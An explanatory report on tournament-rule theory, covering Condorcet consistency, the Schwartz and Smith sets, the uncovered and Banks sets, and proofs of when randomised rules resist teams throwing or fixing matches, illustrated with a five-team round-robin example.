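# Condorcet consistency and the Schwartz set as protection against manipulation of tournament rules

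## How a tournament rule works and how teams can manipulate it

A tournament rule is a method for choosing a champion from the results of a competition in which every team has played every other team. Condorcet consistency requires the rule to choose any team that wins all its matches. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who compared election candidates head to head. Often no team goes undefeated, so theorists have proposed wider requirements that cover those cases. One is that the champion must come from the top cycle, the smallest group of teams whose members all beat every team outside it. When no match ends in a draw, the top cycle is the same as the Schwartz set, which has a different definition that also works for events with draws.

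Both requirements appear to be about fairness. It is a separate question whether they also discourage teams from losing on purpose or fixing matches among themselves. Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz were the first to study this question, in *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament*, and computer scientists have since added more rules and proofs. Recent work, such as *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026), still uses much the same model.

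### The round-robin model

There are n teams and each pair plays exactly once, which makes n(n−1)/2 matches. The basic model has no draws. Mathematicians call the complete set of results a tournament and represent it as a directed graph, with one point for each team and an arrow from the winner of each match to the loser. A knockout cup is not a tournament in this sense, because most pairs never meet.

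The following example with five teams is small enough to check by hand but has most of the features that cause trouble.

| Team | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E | D | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | A | 3 |
| C | D, E | A, B | 2 |
| D | A, E | B, C | 2 |
| E | none | A, B, C, D | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, so these top four teams form a cycle. E loses to all of them.

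A tournament rule gives each team a probability of winning for any table of match results, and the probabilities add up to 1. A rule is deterministic if, for every table, it gives one team probability 1 and the rest 0. The rule has to cover every table that could arise. Five teams play ten matches, so there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible tables, and a rule for five teams assigns five probabilities to each. Teams can manipulate the rule by changing a match result, because this produces a different table, which may give them a better chance of winning.

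One simple rule, which theorists call the Copeland rule, gives the title to the team with the most wins. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) describes it as by far the most common rule for round robins. It needs a way to break ties, and if the organisers draw lots, A and B each win the title with probability 1/2 in the example.

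*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) mentions two other rules that are useful for comparison, which this report calls the lottery rule and the win-share rule. The lottery rule chooses an undefeated team if there is one and otherwise gives every team an equal chance, so each of the five teams in the example has probability 1/5. The win-share rule gives each team a probability proportional to its number of wins: 3/10 each for A and B, 2/10 each for C and D, and 0 for E.

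### Undefeated teams

A Condorcet winner is a team that beats every other team. The example has none, because even A and B have each lost once. But one thrown match would be enough to create one. A would beat all four rivals if D threw its match to A, and B would do so if A threw its match to B.

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it gives the Condorcet winner probability 1 whenever there is one. The Copeland rule is Condorcet-consistent because a team with n−1 wins has beaten every other team, so no other team can have as many wins. The lottery rule is Condorcet-consistent by definition. The win-share rule is not. Even if A won all four of its games, it would get the title with probability only 4/10, and a team that A had beaten would get it with probability 6/10.

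Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a team win the tournament if it beats every other team, is close to essential in sport. Schneider and colleagues find it hard to imagine a successful competition in which someone wins every match and still receives no prize. They contrast this with elections, where the pairwise contests are not held and the public may never learn how they would have come out.

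Condorcet consistency is nonetheless a weak requirement, because it applies only when a Condorcet winner exists. With five teams, there are 5 ways to choose the undefeated team and 64 ways for the other six matches to go, so 320 of the 1,024 possible tournaments have a Condorcet winner. In the remaining 704, Condorcet consistency places no restriction on the rule. With ten teams, only about 2 per cent of possible tournaments have a Condorcet winner. Real competitions produce undefeated champions more often than these counts suggest, because strong teams usually beat weak ones. Still, a rule's behaviour when no team is undefeated matters a great deal, because most of the scope for manipulation lies in those cases.

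### One team throws a match

Under Altman and colleagues' definitions, a team can deliberately lose a match that it would win, but it can win a match that it would lose only if the opponent agrees. For example, D beat A and could have lost on purpose, but A could not have won just by deciding to, because it was presumably already trying. The original table therefore shows the results when every team plays to win, and a manipulation is a change to those results.

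The simplest manipulation is for a single team to throw a match to improve its own chance of winning the tournament. A rule is monotone if this never works. Formally, if T is a tournament in which team i beats team j, and T′ is the same tournament with that one result reversed, then i's probability of winning under T must be at least as high as under T′. This condition also rules out gains from throwing several matches, because those losses can be treated as a series of single reversals, none of which can help the team.

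The Copeland, lottery and win-share rules are all monotone. Under the win-share rule, each match a team throws in the five-team example lowers its share by exactly 1/10. Organisers sometimes adopt non-monotone rules by accident, and four women's doubles pairs were disqualified from the 2012 Olympics for not trying to win, according to the Badminton World Federation's *London 2012* (2012).

The goal of the manipulation considered here is the tournament title. Schneider and colleagues point out that some players instead throw matches for gambling profits, and that no tournament design can prevent this.

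### A group fixes its own matches

Several teams acting together have more options. They can fix the result of any match between two members of the group, because whichever team would have won can agree to lose. A pair controls one match, and a trio controls three, which can come out in eight ways. Results against outsiders stay the same.

Resistance to manipulation by groups and monotonicity, which is resistance to manipulation by single teams, are separate requirements, and researchers usually want both. The Copeland rule is monotone but easy for a pair to exploit, as shown below. Conversely, Altman and colleagues give the example of a competition between two teams where the rule makes the loser champion. The pair can't gain by colluding, since one of them is champion whatever they do, but each team on its own has an incentive to lose.

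By one measure, a group of teams gains when its joint winning probability rises. This is the probability that the champion is one of its members, which equals the sum of the members' individual probabilities of winning. *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (Altman and Kleinberg, 2010) uses this measure in one of two standards for groups.

A rule is Pareto non-manipulable if no group can fix its own matches so that at least one member gains and no member loses. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A rule is strongly non-manipulable if no group can raise its joint winning probability by fixing its own matches, even if some members' chances fall. This is equivalent to requiring that the joint winning probability stay the same however the group fixes its matches, because if one change lowered it, reversing that change would raise it.

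Either standard can apply to groups up to a given size, and much of the literature deals only with pairs.

Suppose, then, that D throws its match to A in the five-team example.

| Rule | A's probability | D's probability | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 1/2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1/2 → 1 |
| Lottery | 1/5 → 1 | 1/5 → 0 | 2/5 → 1 |
| Win-share | 3/10 → 4/10 | 2/10 → 1/10 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

Under the Copeland rule, the fix violates even the Pareto standard. D has two wins and no chance of the title, so it gives up nothing by losing to A, while A's chance of winning the title rises from 50% to 100%. The same situation can arise on the last day of a league season, when a mid-table side plays a contender.

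Under the lottery rule, D does lose its 1/5 chance of winning. The joint winning probability still rises by 3/5, so the rule fails the strong standard. But it meets the Pareto standard in every tournament and for groups of every size, because any manipulation that changes the probabilities lowers at least one member's. The probabilities change only when a Condorcet winner appears, disappears or is replaced by another. If a group creates a Condorcet winner where there was none, that team's loss to another member must have become a win, and the other member's probability drops from 1/n to 0. If a group unseats a Condorcet winner, that team must itself belong to the group, and its probability drops below 1.

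This makes the lottery rule safe in the Pareto sense, but the rule is unappealing because E, which lost every match, has the same chance of winning the tournament as A and B.

The win-share rule is the only one of the three that meets the strong standard. A match between two members of a group gives the group one win whoever wins it, so fixing such matches cannot change the group's total number of wins. Its joint winning probability therefore stays the same. However, the rule is not Condorcet-consistent.

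The example shows how much harder the strong standard is for a Condorcet-consistent rule to meet. Let a, b and d be the probabilities that A, B and D win the title. If D throws its match to A, then A is undefeated and certain to be champion, so the strong standard requires a + d = 1 before any fixing. If A throws its match to B, then B is undefeated, so the standard also requires a + b = 1. Adding the two equations gives 2a + b + d = 2. Since a + b + d cannot be more than 1, a must be 1. The rule therefore has to make A champion with certainty, even though A lost to D and has no more wins than B.

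The Pareto standard is much weaker. Any chance of the title, however small, is enough to deter D from throwing its match. A rule can meet the strong standard in this tournament by making A champion, but Altman and Kleinberg showed that no Condorcet-consistent rule can meet it in every tournament, even against manipulation by pairs.

The right standard depends on what colluding teams can do for each other afterwards. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, describe this in terms of utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to someone. If utility is not transferable, a team cares only about its own chance and will not take a loss for a partner, so the Pareto standard is sufficient. If utility is fully transferable, a pair cares only about the probability that one of them wins, so the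 strong standard is needed. Collusion that benefits both sides does seem to happen. West Germany's 1–0 win over Austria at the 1982 World Cup put both through at Algeria's expense, and DW's *The non-aggression pact of Gijon* (2014) describes two teams that stopped trying to score, though nobody involved has admitted to an agreement.

### Why rules use chance

One reason to study rules that decide a championship partly by lot is symmetry. If three teams beat each other in a circle, only their names distinguish them, so a deterministic rule has to favour one of them by name. Altman and Kleinberg note that organisers can remove any such favouritism by shuffling the names at random before applying the rule. Organisers of knockout events already do something similar when they draw the bracket at random.

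The other reason concerns collusion. Under a deterministic rule, a group's joint winning probability is either 0 or 1. If a fix raises it, it must have been 0, so no member had any chance of winning to give up. Every fix that violates the strong standard therefore violates the Pareto standard too, and the two standards are equivalent. Altman and colleagues proved that, with three or more teams, no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule resists manipulation by pairs. Under a randomized rule the standards can differ, because a team like D may have some chance of winning that it hesitates to give up, such as its 1/5 under the lottery rule.

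Altman and Kleinberg also read the probabilities as a prescribed division of a prize, so that a team with probability 1/5 receives a fifth of the money. On this reading, the strong standard looks less extreme. Suppose the prize is 100. Under the lottery rule, A and D receive 20 each if both play honestly. If D throws the match, A receives 100 and can give D half, which leaves each with 50 instead of 20.

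Pennock and colleagues list some obstacles to such deals in practice. A might not pay, the organisers might punish D if they find out, and losing damages D's reputation. They also note that real teams collude less often than one would expect from the negative theorems, and conclude that real behaviour lies somewhere between the two assumptions about utility.

### Teams are not voters

Elections also produce tournaments, in which candidate x beats candidate y when a majority of voters prefer x to y. However, the large literature on manipulating elections is about manipulation by voters. A voter can submit any ranking without anyone's consent and cares which candidate wins, whereas a team can only lose matches it would have won and cares about winning itself. The best-known result about voters, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is that with three or more possible winners, the only deterministic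 voting rule immune to lying is a dictatorship, where one voter's favourite always wins. Randomisation helps somewhat, but not enough to preserve Condorcet consistency. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) shows that a randomised rule that never rewards lying can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of at most 2/m, where m is the number of candidates. A stronger theorem in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) rules out full Condorcet consistency even if the rule has to deter only voters whose utilities follow a single known pattern. It applies with at least four candidates and five voters, though the proof doesn't cover electorates of exactly six or eight. These results don't settle what teams can do. The lottery rule is Condorcet-consistent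 and monotone, and no group of teams can exploit it without a sacrifice by one of its members.

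## The Schwartz set and related sets of permitted winners

The lottery rule can crown E, which lost all four of its matches, because Condorcet consistency restricts a rule only when some team is undefeated. One way to tighten the requirement is to specify, for every tournament, the set of teams a rule may crown. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have defined many such sets for elections. The definitions below use only the table of pairwise results, so they apply to sport unchanged.

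### The Smith set

A set of teams is dominating if every member beats every team outside it. In the five-team example, A, B, C and D form a dominating set because all four beat E. The whole field is also a dominating set, since no team is outside it. A, B and C do not form one, because D beat A.

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty dominating set. *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2009) gives a short proof that exactly one such set exists. Suppose X and Y are dominating sets and neither contains the other. Then some team x is in X but not in Y, and some team y is in Y but not in X. Since X is dominating, x beats y, and since Y is dominating, y beats x, which is a contradiction. So of any two dominating sets, one contains the other. The whole field is a non-empty dominating set, and because there are finitely many teams, one non-empty dominating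 set must be contained in all the others.

The statistician I. J. Good had published the same result much earlier, in *A Note on Condorcet Sets* (1971). C. J. Goetz had informally suggested calling any dominating set a Condorcet set. Good pointed out that one tournament can have several dominating sets, tried two narrower definitions that had the same defect, and settled on the minimal dominating set. Good's proof that a minimal set always exists has a gap. It removes teams one at a time, each time choosing a team that beats none of the others remaining, but such a team may not exist. In one of Good's own examples, three teams beat each other in a circle, and each of them beats all three teams in a second circle, so all six teams beat somebody. The theorem is still true, because the chain argument does not depend on this step.

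The set is usually named after John H. Smith, although his paper *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) deals mainly with point-scoring voting systems and runoffs. Smith required a voting method to rank the members of a dominating set above everyone else. Peter Fishburn applied this requirement to the smallest such set in 1977.

### The Schwartz set

A set of teams is undominated if no team outside it beats any member. This condition is weaker than that for a dominating set because it allows members to draw with outsiders. An undominated set is minimal if it contains no smaller non-empty undominated set. The Schwartz set consists of every team that belongs to a minimal undominated set.

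Every tournament has at least one minimal undominated set. The whole field is undominated, and if it is not minimal, it contains a smaller undominated set. Because the field is finite, repeatedly choosing a smaller undominated set must end at a minimal one. A tournament can have more than one minimal undominated set. For example, if two teams draw with each other and beat everyone else, each is a minimal undominated set on its own, and the Schwartz set contains both. Because the Schwartz set includes every minimal undominated set, it is uniquely defined for every tournament.

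The Schwartz set grew out of Thomas Schwartz's response to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In *On the Possibility of Rational Policy Evaluation*, Schwartz (1970) blamed the condition that treats rational choice as picking the best option. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no option is best, but it still makes sense to look for a set of options that nothing outside it beats. Schwartz developed this idea in a 1972 article, "Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum", and a 1986 book, *The Logic of Collective Choice*. The Smith set is also called GETCHA, and the Schwartz set is also called GOCHA.

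When there are no draws, the Smith set and the Schwartz set are identical. Every match then has a winner, so no outsider beats a member exactly when every member beats every outsider. The undominated sets are therefore the same as the dominating sets. Since these sets are nested, only one of them is minimal, and it is both the Smith set and the Schwartz set, also called the top cycle.

### Finding the top cycle

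A simple procedure finds the top cycle of any tournament without draws. It starts with a team that has the most wins, then repeatedly adds every team that beats a team already in the set, until there are none left to add.

In the five-team example, A and B have three wins each, so the procedure can start with either. If it starts with A, it adds D, the only team that beat A. It then adds B and C, which both beat D. E beat nobody, so the procedure stops with A, B, C and D. Starting with B gives the same set but takes one more step, adding A, then D, then C.

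The procedure works for three reasons.

- A team with the most wins is always in the top cycle. Suppose k teams are outside it. Each member beats all k of them, while an outsider can beat at most the k − 1 other outsiders.
- The procedure never adds a wrong team. Members of the top cycle beat every outsider, so any team that beats a member must be a member itself.
- The procedure never stops too early. When it stops, no outside team beats anyone in the set, so without draws the set is dominating. It also lies inside the smallest dominating set, so it must be that set.

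*Tournament Solutions*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, describes a version that starts with all the teams tied for most wins. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of matches, so it is practical even for very large events.

A team belongs to the top cycle exactly when it has a chain of wins to every other team. Members of the top cycle therefore have chains to one another, which explains the name. C lost to both A and B, but C beat D, D beat A and A beat B, so C has a chain to both. E has no wins and therefore no chains. To prove the claim in general, take any team t and let S be the set containing t and every team with a chain to t. No team outside S beats a team in S, because it would then have a chain to t as well. S is therefore dominating and contains the whole top cycle, so every member of the top cycle other than t has a chain to t. Conversely,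 a team outside the top cycle beats only other teams outside it, so it has no chain to any member.

The top cycle can have one member but not exactly two. If it had two, one would have beaten the other, and the winner would be a dominating set by itself.

Requiring the winner to come from the top cycle restricts a rule somewhat more often than Condorcet consistency does. Both requirements restrict the rule in the 320 five-team tournaments with a Condorcet winner, and the top-cycle requirement also restricts it in another 160, where the top cycle has three or four teams. In the remaining 544, all five teams are in the top cycle, so a rule may choose any of them. With ten teams, the top cycle includes every team in about 96 per cent of possible tournaments. Smaller top cycles, like undefeated champions, are more common in real competitions than these counts suggest.

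### Where draws separate the two sets

An example with three teams shows the difference. Suppose z beats y, y beats x, and x draws with z. Nobody beats z, so z alone is a minimal undominated set. Any undominated set that contains x must also contain y, which beats x, and any that contains y must also contain z, which beats y. Every undominated set therefore contains z, so no other is minimal, and the Schwartz set is z alone.

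The Smith set is all three teams, because in every smaller set some member failed to beat a team outside it. The sets {z} and {y, z} fail because z did not beat x, and {x, z} fails because x did not beat y. Any set without z fails because nobody beat z. So a draw with the strongest team is enough to bring x into the Smith set, along with y, which lost to z.

The Schwartz set is always contained in the Smith set. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove this by comparing any minimal undominated set X with the Smith set S. X and S must overlap, since otherwise teams in S would beat teams in X, and X would not be undominated. Their overlap is also undominated, because teams outside X beat nobody in X and teams outside S lose to everybody in S. Since X is minimal, the overlap must be all of X, so X lies inside S.

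With draws, a team with the most wins may fall outside the Schwartz set. Suppose p beats q, q beats three other teams, and all other matches are draws. With three points for a win and one for a draw, q finishes top with 9 points and p has 6. The Schwartz set is p alone, because p is unbeaten and every other team lost to p or q. The procedure for the top cycle would therefore start from a team outside the Schwartz set. Even with draws, a team is in the Schwartz set exactly when it has a chain of wins to every team that has one to it.

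Draws also affect how teams can manipulate a rule, but for now every match has a winner again.

### Covered teams

The top cycle still includes C, but B arguably has a stronger claim to win, since B beat C and also beat D and E, the only teams that C beat. In general, a team is covered if some rival beats both it and every team it beats. The uncovered set contains all the other teams.

In the example, B covers C, and each of the other four teams covers E. Nobody covers A, because only D beat A, and D lost to B, which A beat. Nobody covers B, because only A beat B, and A lost to D, which B beat. Nobody covers D, because only B and C beat D, and both lost to A, which D beat. The uncovered set is therefore A, B and D.

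C and D have two wins each, but D survives and C does not, because D beat A. Since A beat B, D can reach B in two steps, while C's shortest chain of wins to B goes through both D and A. A team is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other team in at most two steps. If a team t cannot reach u within two steps, then u beat t and every team that t beat, which is what it means for u to cover t.

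The uncovered set is never empty, because it contains every team with the most wins. A rival that covered such a team would have beaten that team and everyone it beat, and so would have more wins. The teams with the most wins make up the Copeland set, which in the example is A and B. The Copeland rule picks its winner from this set, so it never picks a covered team.

A knockout cup can crown a team that is clearly inferior to another. Suppose A beats B in the first round, D beats A in the next, and C beats E on the other side of the bracket. C then beats D in the final. In *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019) regard this as a reason to call knockouts unfair. The champion still always belongs to the top cycle, because a chain of wins leads from it to every eliminated team.

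Fishburn (1977) and the political scientist Nicholas Miller (1980) independently proposed the uncovered set. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein trace the idea back to a 1959 paper on game theory by Donald Gillies.

### The Banks set

The Banks set is a further refinement. Take a group of teams that can be listed in order so that each one beats everyone below it. The team at the top belongs to the Banks set if no team outside the group beats the whole group.

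In the example, the Banks set is A, B and D, the same as the uncovered set. A heads the list A, B, C, and neither D nor E beat all three. B heads the list B, C, D, and A did not beat all three because it lost to D. D heads the list D, A, and nobody beat both. C is excluded because it can only head lists made from D and E, and B beat everyone on any such list, including C.

A covered team can never be in the Banks set, because the team that covers it also beats everyone it could put on its list. But the Banks set can also leave out an uncovered team, as in a seven-team example from Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein. Team d loses to a, b and c and beats e, f and g. Each of e, f and g beats a different one of a, b and c, so d reaches everyone within two steps and is uncovered. To get into the Banks set, d would need e, f and g on its list together, so that none of a, b and c could beat the whole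 list. But e, f and g beat each other in a circle, so d can list at most two of them, and one of a, b and c always beats d and both of those.

*Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) studies committees that use an amendment procedure, in which members vote on two proposals, then on the winner against a third, and so on. Members who look ahead may vote against the proposal they prefer at an early stage to get a better final result. Banks identified which proposals can win when everyone votes this way, and found that Miller's uncovered set can include some that cannot.

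Deciding whether a particular team belongs to the Banks set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large tournament. It is easy to find one member, though, by going through the teams in any order and keeping each one that beats everyone kept so far. The last team kept is in the Banks set. In the example, the order E, D, C, B, A keeps the first four teams and rejects A, which lost to D, so the method returns B. Schvartzman and colleagues have designed a randomised rule whose possible champions are exactly the members of the Banks set.

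### Which requirements are stricter

Each of these sets can serve as a requirement on tournament rules.

| Requirement | Teams a rule may crown in the example |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | A, B, C, D, E |
| Choose from the top cycle | A, B, C, D |
| Never crown a covered team | A, B, D |
| Choose from the Banks set | A, B, D |
| Choose a team with the most wins | A, B |

Pennock and colleagues prove that the first three requirements in the table become stricter from top to bottom in every tournament, not just this one.

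A rule that never selects a covered team always selects from the top cycle. Let m be any team in the top cycle and o any team outside it. Every team in the top cycle beats every team outside it, so m beats o. Any team that o beats is also outside the top cycle, so m beats that team too. Hence m covers o, and the rule cannot select o.

A rule that always chooses from the top cycle is Condorcet-consistent. If a team is undefeated, that team alone is a dominating set. No non-empty set is smaller, so the top cycle contains only that team, and the rule has to choose it.

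Neither implication works in reverse. The lottery rule is Condorcet-consistent but gives E, which is outside the top cycle, a 1/5 chance of winning. The top cycle rule, which picks uniformly at random from the top cycle, gives C a 1/4 chance of winning although B covers C.

When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only champion that any of the requirements permits. Without one, the top cycle has at least three members, and Schvartzman and colleagues prove that the uncovered set has more than one. Covering cannot form a cycle, so starting from any team and repeatedly moving to a team that covers the current one eventually leads to an uncovered team. If there were only one uncovered team, it would cover all the others and so would have beaten them all, which is impossible without a Condorcet winner.

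The Banks set and the Copeland set, in the bottom two rows of the table, both lie inside the uncovered set. Neither always contains the other, because in some tournaments they have no team in common.

### From a set to a champion

None of these sets is a tournament rule, because a set usually leaves several teams eligible. This is unavoidable when three teams beat each other in a circle, since any definition that ignores their names has to permit all three.

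Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein report that even the Banks set almost always contains every team in large tournaments with random results. They add that actual votes often produce a Condorcet winner, so sets of permitted winners are more selective in practice.

Two rules can therefore choose from the same set but treat the teams in it very differently. The Copeland rule and the top cycle rule both choose from the top cycle, but in the example D has no chance of the title under the Copeland rule and a 1/4 chance under the top cycle rule. If D threw its match to A, it would lose nothing under the Copeland rule but would lose its 1/4 chance under the top cycle rule.

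## The case that choosing from the Schwartz set protects against manipulation

Under the top cycle rule, D has a reason not to throw its match to A, and the same deterrent applies in every tournament without draws. A team can help a rival only by losing a match it would have won, and any team that beats a member of the top cycle is itself in the top cycle. So every team that could help a contender by losing to it has its own chance of winning to protect.

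Altman and Kleinberg proved that the top cycle rule is monotone and Pareto non-manipulable for groups of every size, assuming that each team cares only about its own chance of the title. Their proof is a sketch, and the version below fills in the steps.

### Teams outside the top cycle

Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, no group can profit in the Pareto sense by fixing matches among its members when some team is undefeated. If the undefeated team is outside the group, all its wins stand and the rule must still choose it. If it is in the group, it already wins with probability 1, so any fix that helps a partner lowers its own chance.

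The top cycle extends this protection to tournaments without an undefeated team. Suppose that every member of a group is outside the top cycle. Whatever the group does, every match involving a top cycle team keeps its result. Whether a set of top cycle teams is dominating depends only on those matches, so the top cycle is still dominating and no smaller set inside it is. Since dominating sets are nested, the top cycle is still the smallest one. The group's members therefore have no chance of the title before or after the fix, under any rule that chooses from the top cycle.

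If a sixth team, F, joined the example and lost to A, B, C and D, the top cycle would still be those four teams, however E and F fixed the result of their own match. To get into the top cycle, E would need one of the four to lose to it on purpose.

Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, calls a rule independent of unchosen alternatives if the chosen set stays the same when results change only among the teams left out. Brandt proves that a family of rules including the top cycle has this property, and notes that the uncovered set and the Banks set lack it.

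An example with five new teams shows why this matters for manipulation. U beats W, W beats V, and V beats U. P beats W but loses to U and V. Q beats U and P but loses to V and W. U covers P and V covers Q, so the uncovered set is U, V and W. Suppose Q throws its match to P. Only U and V beat P, and neither covers it, because P now beats both Q and W, while U lost to Q and V lost to W. P therefore joins the uncovered set, and Q remains outside it.

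If the organisers choose at random from the uncovered set, this fix raises P's chance of winning from 0 to 1/4 without lowering Q's. It has no effect under the top cycle rule, because all five teams are in the top cycle before and after the fix. A rule that excludes more weak teams can therefore be easier to manipulate.

### Why the top cycle cannot shrink for free

Groups that include top cycle teams have more power, because they can change the top cycle. They might hope to push out a rival and share its chance of winning. The main step in the proof shows that fixing matches can remove a team outside the group from the top cycle only if it also removes at least one group member.

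To see why, suppose some teams did drop out of the top cycle and none of them belongs to the group. Call these teams the leavers, and call the rest of the old top cycle the stayers.

- After the fix, every stayer beats every leaver, because members of the new top cycle beat everyone outside it.
- The group did not alter any match involving a leaver, since no leaver is in the group. So every stayer beat every leaver in the original results too.
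- The stayers also beat every team outside the old top cycle, because they were members of it.

The stayers were therefore a dominating set in the original tournament, and a smaller one than the top cycle, which contradicts the definition of the top cycle as the smallest dominating set. The argument requires at least one stayer, and there always is one. If the group had a member in the old top cycle, that member is a stayer by assumption. If it had none, the top cycle did not change.

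Monotonicity follows. Consider a team i that would beat team j but throws the match. If i is outside the top cycle, j is too, because outsiders beat only other outsiders, and the result of their match has no effect. If i is in the top cycle and the loss knocks it out, its chance of winning the title falls to zero. If i stays in, j must also be in the new top cycle because it now beats i. The main step, applied with i and j as the group, then shows that no team has dropped out. The top cycle is at least as large as before, and its members have equal chances of winning the title, so i's chance is no larger.

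### No group gains without a sacrifice

Now suppose that a group of any size finds a fix that lowers no member's chance. Every member that was in the top cycle must still be in it, since otherwise its chance would have fallen to zero. By the main step, nobody else has dropped out, so the top cycle is at least as large as before, and the members that were already in it have no better chance than they had.

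A member that started outside the top cycle can gain only by entering it, which would enlarge the set and lower the chance of winning for every team already in it. If the group had a member in the top cycle, that member would be worse off, contrary to the supposition. If it had none, nobody in the group could have entered. So no member gains, and the top cycle rule is Pareto non-manipulable.

The five-team example has ten matches, and the winner of each could lose on purpose. Under the top cycle rule, doing so would have the following effects.

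| Thrown match | New top cycle | Thrower's chance | Opponent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | B | 1/4 → 0 | 1/4 → 1 |
| D to A | A | 1/4 → 0 | 1/4 → 1 |
| C to D | A, B, D | 1/4 → 0 | 1/4 → 1/3 |
| A to C, B to C, or B to D | A, B, C, D | 1/4 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| A, B, C or D to E | A, B, C, D, E | 1/4 → 1/5 | 0 → 1/5 |

Whenever the opponent gains from a thrown match, the thrower's own chance of winning falls. The loss ranges from 1/20, for helping E, to the thrower's entire chance, for making a partner undefeated.

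The lottery rule is just as safe in this sense, but it can crown E, which the top cycle rule excludes.

### Two other rules that choose from the top cycle

Giving every team in the top cycle an equal chance is crude, since C is as likely to win as A. Altman and Kleinberg also studied two rules that favour teams with better records.

The iterative Condorcet rule picks an undefeated team as the winner if there is one. Otherwise it removes teams at random, one at a time, until one team has beaten all the others that remain.

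The randomised voting caterpillar puts the teams in a random order. The first two meet, the winner meets the third, that winner meets the fourth, and so on. The winner of the final match is champion. Each result comes from the table, so nobody plays again. The name comes from the shape of the diagram, a long spine with one new team joining at each step. In *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees*, Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky studied such diagrams as models of committees that vote on proposals in sequence.

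Both rules always choose from the top cycle and give each of its members some chance of winning. In the five-team example, they produce these probabilities.

| Team | Top cycle rule | Iterative Condorcet rule | Voting caterpillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the iterative Condorcet rule, removing E changes nothing, so the result depends on which of the other four is removed first. If D is removed, A is undefeated and wins. If A is removed, B is undefeated and wins. If B or C is removed, the other three form a cycle and each has a 1/3 chance of winning. A therefore wins with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12.

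Altman and Kleinberg showed that both rules are monotone and resist manipulation by pairs in the Pareto sense. A pair controls only the match between its two teams, and a top cycle team that throws a match always lowers its own chance of winning the tournament under either rule.

For the caterpillar, suppose that i is in the top cycle and throws its match to j. The loss cannot help i under any running order, so it is enough to find one order in which i would have won the title but now does not. The top cycle of the field without i must contain a team that i beat. Otherwise all its members would have beaten i and every team outside the cycle, and i would not be in the original top cycle. There are two cases.

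- If j is in this smaller top cycle, some order of the other teams makes j their champion. Put i last, and its match with j decides the title.
- If j is not in it, choose a member k that i beat. Some order of the teams other than i and j makes k their champion. Bring on i, which beats k, and then j, so that i's match with j again decides the title.

In either case i wins the title by playing honestly and loses it to j by throwing the match.

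### How three teams can succeed where two cannot

Three colluding players control the three matches among themselves, so throwing one match can make up for what the group lost by throwing another. Suppose that, under the voting caterpillar, B throws its match to C and C throws its match to D.

| Results | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays to win | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| B throws its match to C | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
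| C also throws its match to D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

B's chance of winning falls by 1/6 when it loses to C, then recovers when C loses to D. C gains 1/6 and then loses it. D's chance rises from 1/4 to 5/12, and A's falls by the same amount. Because D gains and neither of its partners ends up worse off, the rule fails the Pareto standard for groups of three.

The same fix would not work under the iterative Condorcet rule, because B's chance would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. Altman and Kleinberg needed a six-team tournament to show that this rule also fails against trios. In one example of that size, the trio is F, G and H, where F beats G, G beats H and H beats F. Among the other three teams, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. F also beats X, G beats Y and H beats Z, but the trio loses all its other matches against X, Y and Z.

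Each member of the trio starts with a 1/10 chance of winning. If all three matches within the trio go the other way, each member's chance rises by only 1/180, to 19/180. Under the top cycle rule, all six teams have a 1/6 chance before and after the change.

Giving every top cycle team a positive probability is not enough to meet the Pareto standard, although Altman and Kleinberg conclude that organisers can easily meet it this way, even for large groups. In their own caterpillar example, every top cycle team has a positive probability, yet the rule fails the standard. The proof for the top cycle rule also relies on the chances being equal.

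Even pairs of teams can exploit some rules of this kind. Pennock and colleagues examined a rule based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The rule gives a team a high score for beating teams with high scores. Applied to the top cycle in the five-team example, it gives A and D 4/13 each, B 3/13 and C 2/13. If A throws its match to C, A keeps its 4/13 and C rises to 3/13.

A knockout with a random draw also chooses from the top cycle, but it can leave some members with no chance of winning. If A, B, C and D enter one, D cannot win, because it would need two victories and it beats only A. D therefore loses nothing by throwing its match to A, and doing so raises A's chance of winning from 2/3 to 1.

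### Teams that care only about their own title

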